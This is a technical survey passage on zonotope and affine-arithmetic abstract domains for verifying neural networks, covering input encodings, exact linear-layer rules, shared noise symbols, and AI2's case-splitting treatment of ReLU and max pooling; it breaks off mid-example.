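# Zonotope and affine-arithmetic abstract domains for neural network verification

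## What a zonotope is and what it is used to prove

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a stated condition on every input in a given set, not just on the inputs tested. One family of methods sends the whole set through the network layer by layer and examines the set that comes out. This requires storing infinite sets in finite memory, and zonotopes are one way to do this. A zonotope is a convex shape with flat faces that is symmetric about its center, such as a parallelogram or a cube.

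### The verification problem

A neural network is a function N that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as one score per possible label. Most layers compute weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then apply a simple non-linear function to each sum. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Given a set X of inputs and a set C of acceptable outputs, the verification problem is to prove that N(x) lies in C for every x in X.

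For some networks, the condition is an engineering requirement. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, cite one for ACAS Xu, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance: if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1500. Conditions for image classifiers are harder to specify because nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Verifiers therefore check a weaker property, local robustness, which requires that every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most a small number δ receives the same label as that image. X is the set of these images, and C is the set of score lists in which the original label ranks first. The property covers only images close to the original, and it can hold even if the original label is wrong.

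Even one neighborhood contains too many inputs to check one by one. *AI2*, by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, gives the example of an image of a handwritten 8 in which 84 bright pixels may each be brightened by any amount up to the maximum. With pixel values stored as 64-bit numbers, that gives more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images. Computing the set of outputs exactly is also hard. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so all known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network.

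The alternative is over-approximation. Instead of the exact output set N(X), the analysis computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set lies inside C, then so does N(X), and the proof is complete. The theory behind this is abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977 for the analysis of ordinary programs. It starts with the choice of an abstract domain, meaning a family of shapes such as boxes or zonotopes. Each operation in the network then needs an abstract transformer: a rule that takes a shape before the operation to a shape that covers every possible result after it. Write γ(a) for the set of points in a shape a, f for the operation and f# for its transformer. The transformer is sound if, for every shape a,

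f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

A sound transformer never leaves out a value that the operation can produce. Chaining sound transformers gives a sound transformer for the whole chain of operations, so an analysis of a deep network needs one correct rule per type of layer and no separate soundness argument for each network.

The drawback is that a proof can fail even when the property is true. In an example from Gehr and colleagues, the inputs are the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the operation sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂). The first output coordinate takes the values −1, 1, −1 and 2, so it is always at least −2. The smallest box around the four inputs lets x₁ range from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 1 to 3. That box has a corner at (0, 3), where the first output coordinate is −3, so the proof that it is at least −2 fails because of a point that was never an input. A failed proof shows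 only that the output shape reaches outside C. Either the network violates the condition or the shape is too loose, and only a concrete input with a bad output can prove the property false. The tool by Lemesle and colleagues therefore returns "unknown" when its approximation is not tight enough to decide.

### What intervals lose

Boxes require the least computation of any abstract domain. They store only a lower and an upper bound for each value, and interval arithmetic combines these bounds. The result can be too wide because the bounds don't record whether two operands are the same quantity. For example, if x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic computes the lower bound of x − x as −1 − 1 and the upper bound as 1 − (−1). This gives [−2, 2], although x − x is always 0.

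This problem is common in neural networks because every neuron in a layer typically takes the same values from the previous layer as input. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a tiny network that adds an input to its own negation. Its output is always 0, but for inputs in [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. A second example passes one input through two parallel ReLUs. For inputs in [0, 1], the actual outputs are pairs of equal numbers, which form a line segment, but interval arithmetic gives the whole unit square.

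Comba and Stolfi, in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics*, evaluate x(10 − x) for x between 4 and 6. The true range is [24, 25], but interval arithmetic gives [16, 36], which is 20 times too wide. In a deep computation, the overestimation factors of successive stages tend to multiply, which they call error explosion. Tightening the bounds by splitting the input range takes many pieces, because the relative error of each step hardly depends on the width of its input. Bounds that are a thousand times too wide need roughly a thousand pieces.

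### Affine forms

The remedy is to record where the uncertainty in each value comes from. A noise symbol is a variable ε that may take any value in [−1, 1]. An affine form writes one neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₙεₙ.

The weights are known numbers, and each noise symbol stands for one source of uncertainty. A quantity about which nothing is known except that it lies between l and u becomes (l + u)/2 + ((u − l)/2)ε, with a noise symbol that appears nowhere else. In the other direction, the lowest and highest values of an affine form are its interval bounds:

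x₀ − (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) and x₀ + (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

The form reaches its upper bound when every noise symbol with a positive weight equals 1 and every one with a negative weight equals −1.

The affine forms of two neurons can share a noise symbol, whereas intervals have no such sharing. If x lies in [−1, 1], its affine form is ε₁, so x − x is ε₁ − ε₁, which is exactly 0. Any operation that only adds values, multiplies them by constants or shifts them is also exact, because it acts directly on the constants and weights.

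Other operations need an approximation. Comba and Stolfi's method replaces the true result with a nearby affine form and adds one new noise symbol, whose weight is large enough to cover the worst error of the replacement. In the example above, x is 5 + ε₁ and 10 − x is 5 − ε₁, so the product is 25 − ε₁². Their simplest multiplication rule covers the squared term with a new symbol and returns 25 + ε₂, with bounds [24, 26]. These bounds are twice the true width, compared with 20 times for interval arithmetic. The new symbol depends on ε₁, but all later steps treat it as independent, so errors that would cancel in the exact computation may add up instead. ReLU also needs an approximation, and zonotope methods for networks differ mainly in how they approximate it.

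### From affine forms to zonotopes

A layer has many neurons, each with its own affine form over a common list of noise symbols. Put the constants into a vector c and the weights into a matrix G, with one row per neuron and one column per noise symbol. The possible joint values of the layer are then the points

c + Gε, with every entry of ε between −1 and 1.

This set is the zonotope. Its center is c, and each column of G is a generator: the vector of weights that one noise symbol has across all neurons. (Usage varies. Lemesle and colleagues apply the word "generator" to single weights, and Albarghouthi applies it to the noise symbols.)

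A two-dimensional zonotope is easy to draw one generator at a time. In an example from Albarghouthi, the pair (2 + ε₁, 3 + ε₁ + ε₂) has its center at (2, 3). The first generator, (1, 1), stretches this point into a segment from (1, 2) to (3, 4). The second, (0, 1), sweeps the segment one unit up and one unit down, which produces a parallelogram with corners at (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 5) and (3, 3). The interval bounds are [1, 3] and [1, 5], and they form a box with twice the area of the parallelogram.

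More generators give more edges. Goubault and Putot (2009), in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, use the two forms

x = 20 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₃ + 3ε₄
y = 10 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄.

The center is (20, 10) and the generators are (−4, −2), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1). No two generators are parallel, so each contributes one pair of parallel edges and the shape is an octagon. The interval bounds are [11, 29] for x and [6, 14] for y. But x reaches 29 only when ε₁ is −1 and both ε₃ and ε₄ are 1, and then y equals 11 + ε₂, which is between 10 and 12. The octagon excludes the corners of the box, which make up about 30% of the box's area.

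A zonotope is centrally symmetric because reversing the sign of every noise symbol turns the point c + Gε into c − Gε, its reflection through the center. This symmetry keeps the storage simple but limits what the domain can express. A straight cut through a zonotope usually leaves two pieces that are not centrally symmetric and so are not zonotopes. ReLU makes this kind of cut at zero because it treats negative and positive values differently.

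In the four-point example, Gehr and colleagues enclose the four inputs in the zonotope (1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃). The first output coordinate is then 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, with bounds −2 and 2, and the property that the box could not prove holds for every point of the zonotope. The actual outputs also satisfy a stronger property, that this coordinate is at least −1, but the zonotope cannot prove it because its lower bound is −2. A general convex polyhedron can, because it may use any set of linear inequalities and need not be symmetric.

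Noise symbols tie each value to the inputs, so a zonotope that fits more tightly can still give a looser bound if it loses those ties. Goubault and Putot demonstrate this with a function that returns x + 1 when x is at least 0 and x − 1 otherwise, for x in [−1, 1]. Their analysis stores the input as ε₁ and the result as ε₁ + η, where η is a new noise symbol, and so bounds the difference between result and input by [−1, 1]. Another zonotope fits the graph of the function more closely, but it uses fresh noise symbols for both coordinates. This removes the link to the original input, and the bound on the same difference grows to [−3, 3].

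### Origins

Comba and Stolfi published affine arithmetic in 1993 for use in computer graphics, including ray tracing. They noted that the joint range of several affine forms is a center-symmetric polytope. Zonotopes entered verification separately, through reachability analysis, which computes all the states that a physical or technical system can reach. Albarghouthi credits the zonotope domain to Girard's 2005 work on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. Kühn had already applied zonotopes to dynamical systems in 1998.

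Program analysis joined the two strands. *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+*, by Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, presented affine forms in 2009 as an abstract domain in APRON, a public library of such domains. Its measurements on digital filters, short programs that repeatedly combine recent inputs and outputs, place zonotopes between boxes and polyhedra. For a small filter whose true output range is close to [−1.09, 2.75], boxes gave no finite bound, polyhedra gave [−1.30, 2.82] and Taylor1+ gave [−5.40, 7.07]. For a larger industrial filter, Taylor1+ took half a second, while the polyhedra analysis was stopped unfinished after more than 24 hours. The loose bounds of Taylor1+ are due in large part to the filter's endless loop. When the small filter was analyzed for a fixed number of rounds, the Taylor1+ ranges stayed very close to the exact ones. That case is closer to an ordinary neural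 network, which has a fixed number of layers.

Gehr and colleagues were the first to apply zonotopes to neural networks, in 2018, with AI2, an analyzer that splits each ReLU into cases. The same year, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues) presented DeepZ, which handles an uncertain ReLU with a single new noise symbol.

### Two objects named "hybrid zonotope"

The term "hybrid zonotope" has two unrelated senses in this literature. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) use it in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* to mean a zonotope plus one independent error per neuron, for which "zonotope with box term" is a clearer name. It is still an ordinary zonotope, convex and symmetric, but some of its generators affect only one neuron each, so a program can store those generators as a single list. Program analysis has a similar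 object, the perturbed affine forms in Goubault and Putot's *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (2008). In their 2009 framework, several variables can share the added noise symbols, so the box term is a special case.

In control theory, "hybrid zonotope" means something else. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) introduced it as a set representation for systems whose behavior branches at discrete switches. It extends the constrained zonotope, whose noise symbols must also satisfy linear equations, by adding symbols that can only be −1 or 1. Each choice of signs selects one constrained zonotope, and the whole set is the union of them all, as *pyspect* (2025) also describes it. The term "mixed-integer hybrid zonotope" distinguishes this object from the zonotope with a box term. The union can be non-convex and asymmetric, and for certain piecewise-linear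 systems it represents the reachable set exactly. A zonotope with a box term generally cannot do that, so whether a claim of exactness for "hybrid zonotopes" holds depends on which object is meant.

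## Encoding the inputs and passing them through linear layers

The analysis starts by encoding the input set X as a zonotope. Points in the zonotope that lie outside X can make the proof fail, and the proof doesn't cover any part of X that the zonotope leaves out. Several common input sets can be encoded exactly.

### Input sets that are zonotopes

The input set for local robustness is usually an L∞ ball of radius δ around an image x, where the L∞ norm measures distance by the largest difference at any one pixel. Each pixel can change by up to δ whatever the others do, so each needs its own noise symbol:

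pixel i = xᵢ + δεᵢ.

The center is the image itself, and the generator matrix is δ times the identity matrix. Images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 pixels, so the zonotope has 784 generators. Pixel values are also limited to a range, often [0, 1], and *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2020) clips the ball to this range, which still gives a box. For example, a pixel of 0.95 that may change by 0.1 ranges over [0.85, 1] and becomes 0.925 + 0.075ε.

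The brightening region of Gehr and colleagues needs fewer generators. Every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ may take any value from its current one up to 1, and all other pixels stay fixed. For a three-pixel image (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) and δ = 0.2, the zonotope is

(0.6, 0.925 + 0.075ε₁, 0.95 + 0.05ε₂).

The first pixel has no uncertainty, so its row in the generator matrix contains only zeros. The handwritten 8 therefore needs only 84 generators for its 784 pixels, one for each bright pixel. The original image is a corner of this zonotope, where every noise symbol equals −1, and the center is a slightly brighter image.

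A line segment between two images a and b takes a single generator, however many pixels they have:

(a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2)ε.

Such a segment can describe an image that brightens evenly across all pixels. The smallest box around it can need 784 generators, and it also contains images in which each pixel brightens by a different amount. The right set depends on the property being verified. Gehr and colleagues chose independent brightening for their tests because a shadow may leave only part of an image brighter.

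Some sets have few parameters but are not zonotopes. For example, the rotated versions of an image depend only on the angle, but they form a curve because the pixels do not change linearly with the angle. Gehr and colleagues suggest covering such a set with several zonotopes. Lemesle and colleagues point out that no general algorithm turns an arbitrary set into a zonotope. The fallback is to enclose the set in a box and give each dimension its own symbol.

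Text raises the same difficulty because the possible inputs are separate points. To cover synonym substitutions, Albarghouthi represents each word by a number and takes the interval from the smallest to the largest number among its synonyms. The resulting box also contains numbers that correspond to no word, and it is tight only if synonyms have similar numbers. For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls an L∞ ball around the word vectors the standard choice. This ball has an exact encoding, but a proof about it covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies inside the ball.

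### Why an L2 ball is different

The L2 norm measures the straight-line distance between two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. It suits perturbations that change a few pixels a lot. Albarghouthi gives the example of a handwritten 7 with a small white dot added to the black background. The distance between the two images is 1 in both the L2 and L∞ norms. But the L∞ ball of radius 1 also contains the all-black and all-white images, while the L2 ball of radius 1 allows large changes at only a few pixels.

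An L2 ball is not a zonotope. Goubault and Putot describe a zonotope as the image of a cube under a linear map. Such an image has finitely many flat faces, so no finite list of generators reproduces the ball's curved surface. More generators give a closer fit. In two dimensions, a square around a circle has two generators and exceeds the circle's area by 27%, while a regular octagon has four and exceeds it by about 5%. Albarghouthi notes that a circle has a tightest surrounding box but no tightest surrounding zonotope, because one can always add more faces.

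The simplest option is to use the surrounding box, which is the L∞ ball of the same radius. This is sound but can make the proof impossible. In the white dot example, the box contains every image with pixel values between 0 and 1, so the proof could succeed only if the network gave all of them the same label.

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, instead change the condition on the noise symbols. Their multi-norm zonotope can represent L1 and L2 balls exactly. It has a second group of symbols φ, which share one bound on their p-norm:

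‖φ‖ₚ = (|φ₁|ᵖ + |φ₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p).

For p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute values, for p = 2 it is the ordinary length, and for p = ∞ it stands for the largest absolute value. The set consists of the points

c + Aφ + Gε, with ‖φ‖ₚ ≤ 1 and every entry of ε between −1 and 1.

The encoding of an L2 ball of radius r around an image uses the image as c, r times the identity matrix as A, and no ordinary symbols. Later layers add ordinary symbols to represent their approximation errors.

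The bounds of a neuron need a new formula because the symbols in φ cannot all reach 1 together. Write the neuron as x₀ + a·φ + g·ε, where a and g are its lists of weights. Hölder's inequality states that |a·φ| is at most ‖a‖_q ‖φ‖ₚ, where q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some allowed φ always reaches this limit. The lowest and highest values are therefore

x₀ − ‖a‖_q − ‖g‖₁ and x₀ + ‖a‖_q + ‖g‖₁.

The q-norm is the dual norm of the p-norm. For p = 2 it is the ordinary length of the weight vector, for p = 1 it is the largest absolute weight, and for p = ∞ it is the sum of absolute weights, as in an ordinary zonotope. The gap between the L2 bound and the bound from a surrounding box grows with the number of inputs. If a neuron adds 100 pixels and the input set is an L2 ball of radius r, the sum can move by at most √100 × r = 10r, while the box gives a bound of 100r.

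Bonaert and colleagues used multi-norm zonotopes in DeepT, a verifier for transformers. On average, DeepT proved robustness for radii 28 times as large as the best earlier method could. In control theory, *Ellipsotopes* (2021) uses a similar construction, which combines ellipsoids and zonotopes by dividing the symbols into groups and bounding each group in the 2-norm. *Bridging Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Statistical Estimation via Constrained Matrix Convex Generators* (2026) gives each group its own norm, with p = ∞ for disturbances with fixed limits and p = 2 for Gaussian noise.

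### The exact rule for linear layers

The weighted sums in a fully connected layer form an affine map, x ↦ Wx + b, with weight matrix W and bias vector b. This map takes a zonotope with center c and generator matrix G exactly to the zonotope with center Wc + b and generator matrix WG.

The proof takes one line of algebra. For every choice of ε,

W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε.

Every point of the old zonotope has the form c + Gε, and by the equation, its image lies in the new zonotope. Every point of the new zonotope also comes from some ε, so it is the image of c + Gε. The new zonotope is therefore exactly the image of the old one, and this step adds no error in exact arithmetic. It also adds no noise symbols, because each generator g becomes Wg and the bias moves only the center. The same argument applies to multi-norm zonotopes, with WA in place of A.

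The equation holds for each value of ε, which is a stronger property than equality of the two sets. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) include in their statement of the rule that the equality remains true after fixing some of the symbols at particular values. For example, setting ε₁ to 1 in the output gives exactly the outputs of the inputs for which ε₁ is 1.

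*Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube. The cube contains all values of the noise symbols, and a linear layer changes only the direction and scale of the projection. If a layer maps 784 pixels to 10 scores, the new zonotope lies in 10 dimensions but is still a shadow of the 784-dimensional cube.

The rule does not depend on the size of the network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies it to language models using CORA, a reachability analysis toolbox that represents the input set as a zonotope.

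### How shared symbols keep correlations

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1], and a first layer that computes

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂.

A second layer computes a₁ + a₂. This sum equals 2x₁, so its true range is [−2, 2].

Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for both a₁ and a₂. These results are exact because each input occurs only once in each expression. The error arises in the second layer, where interval arithmetic adds the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately and returns [−4, 4]. The sum could reach 4 only if a₁ and a₂ both equaled 2, but a₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and a₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

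The zonotope analysis writes the inputs as ε₁ and ε₂. The first layer gives a₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and a₂ = ε₁ − ε₂, and in the second layer the two ε₂ terms cancel:

a₁ + a₂ = 2ε₁, with bounds [−2, 2].

A common mistake is to re-box the zonotope between layers, replacing it with its interval bounds and giving each neuron a fresh symbol. This is easy to do by accident because a program already needs the bounds for the ReLU step and can pass them on in place of the affine forms. In the example, re-boxing after the first layer turns a₁ into 2ε₃ and a₂ into 2ε₄. The sum is then 2ε₃ + 2ε₄, and its bounds are [−4, 4] again. The result is sound but only as precise as interval analysis, despite the extra computation zonotopes require.

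The error from re-boxing compounds with depth. Suppose a network applies the same sum-and-difference layer ten times, with nothing in between. Two applications multiply both inputs by 2, so ten multiply them by 32, and the exact range of each output is [−32, 32]. With re-boxing, every layer doubles the bounds, which gives [−1024, 1024]. A zonotope analysis also loses some correlation at the ReLUs between a real network's linear layers, but only at neurons whose input can be both negative and positive.

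Re-boxing can be deliberate. Mirman, Singh and Vechev use an operation they call decorrelation, which adds up the absolute values of a neuron's coefficients on shared error symbols and assigns the total to an error term that belongs to that neuron alone. This keeps each neuron's bounds the same at that point and reduces computation in later layers, but errors that would have canceled in those layers no longer cancel.

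### Convolution, normalization and average pooling

The affine rule applies to any layer that multiplies values by fixed numbers and adds them up. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Gehr and colleagues write this as a matrix multiplication. In their example, a 2 × 2 filter moves over a 4 × 4 image and produces a 3 × 3 output, so the matrix has 9 rows and 16 columns. Each row contains the filter's four weights in the columns for the pixels the filter covers at that position, and zeros elsewhere.

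A program can run the convolution on the center and on each generator, arranged in the shape of an image, without building this matrix. The bias applies only to the center. Adding it to the generators as well can make the analysis unsound. For example, a bias of −1 would turn a generator weight of 1 into 0 and erase a real source of variation.

Batch normalization is affine once training has ended. It computes

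y = α(x − m)/s + β,

where α, β, the mean m and the standard deviation s are all fixed numbers, so it scales each neuron's weights by α/s and shifts its constant. Layer normalization, which is common in transformers, computes m and s afresh from the current values. Subtracting the mean is still linear, but dividing by the standard deviation is not, so that step needs an approximation.

Average pooling replaces each patch of an image with its mean. For a 2 × 2 patch, all four weights are 1/4. If the input set is an L∞ ball of radius δ, the mean can change by up to δ, because all four pixels can increase by δ at once. If the input set is an L2 ball of radius r, the dual-norm formula gives r × √(4 × (1/4)²) = r/2, so a multi-norm zonotope gives half the bound of the surrounding box. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each patch, is not linear. Reshaping and flattening only rearrange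 the rows of c and G.

### Residual additions

A residual block sends a value h through two branches. One applies further layers to compute F(h), and the other, the shortcut, leaves h unchanged. The block returns their sum, h + F(h). Addition is linear, and Lemesle and colleagues' rule for it is to add the constants and then add the weights symbol by symbol. This works only if both branches use the same noise symbols for the same sources of uncertainty.

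Suppose that h is ε₁ and that F(h) comes out as −0.5ε₁ + 0.1ε₂, where ε₂ covers an approximation error inside the branch. The shortcut does not contain ε₂, so its weight there is 0. The sum is

ε₁ + (−0.5ε₁ + 0.1ε₂) = 0.5ε₁ + 0.1ε₂,

with bounds [−0.6, 0.6]. If the program gives the shortcut a separate symbol ε₃, the sum becomes ε₃ − 0.5ε₁ + 0.1ε₂, with bounds [−1.6, 1.6]. This mistake is easy to make with a general library for sets, where the sum of two zonotopes often means the Minkowski sum: every point of one plus every point of the other. That operation places the two lists of generators side by side and treats them as independent. It is correct for unrelated quantities, but here both branches start from the same h.

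Using one symbol for two separate error sources can make the analysis leave out real outputs and accept a false proof. This is worse than using separate symbols for a shared source, which only loosens the bounds. It can happen when both branches contain approximations, because each branch creates new symbols, and a program that numbers them separately may store two unrelated errors in the same column. An error of 0.1ε₄ in one branch and an error of −0.1ε₅ in the other would then cancel, although their true sum can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2.

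A program can avoid both mistakes by giving every symbol a permanent identifier and matching columns by identifier before each addition. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* does this for a more general kind of zonotope. Athavale and colleagues face the same problem when they compare two runs of a network, and insert columns of zeros wherever one run lacks a symbol the other has. They note that without this alignment, their bound on the difference between the runs would be no tighter than subtracting one zonotope from the other.

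## Handling ReLU by splitting into cases: the AI2 method

Zonotopes pass through linear layers exactly, but the ReLU that follows usually requires an approximation. Suppose a neuron's input has lower bound l and upper bound u. If l ≥ 0, ReLU leaves the neuron's affine form unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, the form becomes 0. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and no single affine rule is exact because ReLU keeps the neuron's value in one part of the zonotope and replaces it with zero in the other. AI2, the 2018 analyzer by Gehr and colleagues, cuts the zonotope where the neuron's value is zero, applies the right affine rule to each part, and encloses both results in a new zonotope.

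### Networks as conditional affine functions

Gehr and colleagues first rewrite the network as a conditional affine transformation, which is a function built from affine maps Wx + b, lists of cases, and compositions of such functions. Each case has a condition and a function to apply when the condition holds. The conditions may only combine comparisons of the forms xᵢ ≥ xⱼ, xᵢ ≥ 0 and xᵢ < 0.

A ReLU layer with n neurons becomes a composition of n steps, one per neuron. Step i is

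ReLUᵢ(x) = x if xᵢ ≥ 0, and Zᵢx if xᵢ < 0,

where Zᵢ is the identity matrix with row i replaced by zeros. Both cases are affine, so the exact rule for linear layers covers them. The analysis also needs two operations that split a shape and put the pieces back together:

- The meet a ⊓ E covers every point of the shape a that satisfies the condition E.
- The join a ⊔ b covers every point of a and every point of b.

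Both may include extra points. The transformer for one neuron is then

ReLUᵢ#(a) = (a ⊓ (xᵢ ≥ 0)) ⊔ Zᵢ(a ⊓ (xᵢ < 0)).

This is sound because the join contains the correct output for every point x in a. If xᵢ ≥ 0, ReLUᵢ leaves x unchanged, and x is in the left-hand meet, so it is also in the join. If xᵢ < 0, x is in the right-hand meet, and Zᵢ maps it to the correct output, which is also in the join. When no point of a satisfies one of the conditions, an implementation that detects this returns the empty set for that meet, and the join returns the other piece unchanged.

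This rule works for any domain with a meet, a join and a rule for affine maps, so AI2 can use the boxes, zonotopes or polyhedra from the APRON library.

### The three-symbol example

The four-point example from the first section continues with a ReLU on each coordinate. After the linear layer, the zonotope around the four inputs is z₁:

x₁ = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃
x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃.

The bounds are [−2, 2] for x₁ and [1, 3] for x₂, so only the first neuron is unstable. The goal is to prove that output 2 is never below output 1.

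For the meet with x₁ ≥ 0, Gehr and colleagues keep both affine forms and narrow the range of ε₂ from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], which gives z₂. For the meet with x₁ < 0, they narrow the range to [−1, 0], which gives z₃.

z₂ contains every point of z₁ with x₁ ≥ 0. At any fixed value of x₂, the terms 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₃ range over an interval [−r, r], with r between 0 and 1. In z₁, ε₂ ranges over [−1, 1], so x₁ ranges over [−r − 1, r + 1]. Restricting ε₂ to [0, 1] in z₂ shrinks the range of x₁ to [−r, r + 1]. This keeps every value from 0 upward, but also the values from −r to 0, which the condition should have removed. These spurious points form a triangle with corners at (−1, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 3), which is a quarter of the area of z₂. They remain because the exact intersection is not a zonotope.

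The narrowing keeps every point in the set, but it excludes some noise-symbol values that produce those points. For example, ε = (1, −0.5, −1) gives x₁ = 0.5 although ε₂ is negative. The resulting point, (0.5, 2), isn't lost, because ε = (0.5, 0, −0.5) also produces it. But if the layer had a third neuron equal to ε₂, the original symbols would give the point (0.5, 2, −0.5), and the narrowed zonotope would exclude it. A general implementation therefore has to check that the narrowing is correct for the whole layer before using it.

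The remaining steps are short. The case x₁ ≥ 0 leaves z₂ as it is. The case x₁ < 0 sets the first coordinate of z₃ to zero, which leaves the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3). This segment lies inside z₂, so z₂ is itself a valid join. The second neuron is always at least 1, so its ReLU changes nothing. With y₁ and y₂ as the two outputs,

y₂ − y₁ = 2 − ε₂ + ε₃ ≥ 2 − 1 − 1 = 0,

and the proof is complete. It can't exclude ties, and ties do occur: the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) produce the outputs (1, 1) and (2, 2).

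The final zonotope still includes the spurious triangle. It contains (−1, 2), so the analysis fails to prove y₁ ≥ 0, even though a ReLU can never output a negative number. The join added no points in this example, but in general it can.

### How the meet narrows noise symbols

For the meet, AI2 refers to a method from program analysis, where every "if" statement raises the same problem. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot point out in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (2010) that an intersection generally has no best enclosing zonotope. When a program tests an inequality, their method leaves the affine forms unchanged and records what the test implies about the noise symbols. The record that takes the least computation is one interval per symbol.

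Suppose that the condition is x₀ + x₁ε₁ + … + xₙεₙ ≥ 0. For a symbol εₖ with a positive weight, the other terms can contribute at most the sum of their absolute weights, so

εₖ ≥ −(x₀ + Σ|xᵢ|)/xₖ, with the sum over all i ≥ 1 except k.

If a neuron is 0.5 + ε₁, requiring it to be nonnegative gives ε₁ ≥ −0.5, and the meet is exact. In the three-symbol example, the formula gives only ε₂ ≥ −(0.5 + 0.5)/1 = −1, which was already known. The other two symbols do not narrow either, so the meet returns all of z₁. The proof that y₂ ≥ y₁ still holds, because 2 − ε₂ + ε₃ is nonnegative for all symbols in [−1, 1]. But deep in a network, a neuron may depend on hundreds of symbols with similar weights, and then the condition often does not narrow the interval of any single symbol.

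Narrowing helps more when one symbol dominates. In a test program by Ghorbal and colleagues, x starts in [0, 10], and one branch runs only if x² − x is negative, which means x is between 0 and 1. The method narrows x to about [0, 2.77] in that branch, which lowers the upper bound on the program's result from at least 100 to 9.72 (the true maximum is 3).

Their framework also allows octagons or polyhedra in place of the intervals. These record relations between symbols but require more computation. Researchers are still looking for tighter enclosures. In 2024 Jauberthie presented a method that encloses the intersection of two zonotopes in a third, and tested it in simulations of a vehicle model.

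### What the join forgets

The join by Ghorbal and colleagues treats one variable at a time, comparing its two affine forms symbol by symbol. If a symbol's two weights have the same sign, the join keeps at most the smaller one. Otherwise it keeps neither. A new noise symbol then covers the remaining difference.

For ReLU, this can remove the link between a neuron's output and its input. If the input is ε₁, the output is ε₁ in the positive case, with ε₁ narrowed to [0, 1], and 0 in the negative case. The smaller weight on ε₁ is 0, so the join drops ε₁ and returns 0.5 + 0.5η, where η is the new symbol. The output bounds [0, 1] are still correct, but the analysis now bounds the output minus the input by [−1, 2], when the true range is [0, 1].

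The same rule would break the proof in the three-symbol example. The first coordinate ranges over [−1, 2] in z₂ and equals 0 on the segment, and the rule encloses both in 0.5 + 1.5η. The lower bound of y₂ − y₁ then falls from 0 to −1. The proof by Gehr and colleagues avoids this by using the fact that z₂ already contains the segment. Detecting such containment is slow in general. In the framework of Ghorbal and colleagues, the exact comparison of two zonotopes, which is slightly stricter than containment, takes time exponential in the number of symbols.

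The classical zonotope join can lose linear relations between variables that a convex hull, the smallest convex set containing both pieces, would keep. *An accurate join for zonotopes, preserving affine input/output relations* (2012) presents a join that handles all variables together and preserves some of these relations.

### Max pooling as a choice between cases

Max pooling fits the same scheme, with one case per candidate for the maximum. For a 2 × 2 patch with values x₁ to x₄, the case for x₃ has the condition

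x₃ ≥ x₁ and x₃ ≥ x₂ and x₃ ≥ x₄,

and its affine map keeps x₃ and deletes the other three values. In an example from Gehr and colleagues, the patch contains 0, 1, 2 and −4, so this case applies and the output is 2. The values of a patch are not adjacent when a program stores the image as one long list, so a permutation first brings them together. Then the network handles one patch after another.

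On a zonotope, each patch takes four meets, each with three comparisons, and a join of the results. The step is exact if one candidate is always the largest. For example, if one pixel lies in [0.8, 1] and the other three stay below 0.5, the meets for those three are empty and only one case remains. When the candidates' ranges overlap, the join can lose a lot of precision. Suppose two candidates have the forms ε₁ and ε₂, which share no symbol, and the others are always lower. The variable-by-variable join then returns a fresh symbol with bounds [−1, 1], so the analysis no longer links the output to either pixel.

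### Keeping several zonotopes apart

The analysis can also postpone the join. A powerset domain represents a set of points as the union of several zonotopes, and its join combines the two lists of zonotopes. This avoids the extra points that a single enclosing zonotope would add, but each unstable neuron can double the number of zonotopes, so ten such neurons can produce 1,024.

Gehr and colleagues therefore use a bounded powerset with at most N zonotopes. When a set exceeds the limit, AI2 repeatedly replaces two of its zonotopes with their ordinary join. It chooses the pair whose bounding boxes have the closest centers, a heuristic that does not guarantee the smallest loss of precision. With N = 64, six unstable neurons can be enough to reach the limit.

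Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give an example where two pieces suffice and one does not. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1], and the hidden layer computes

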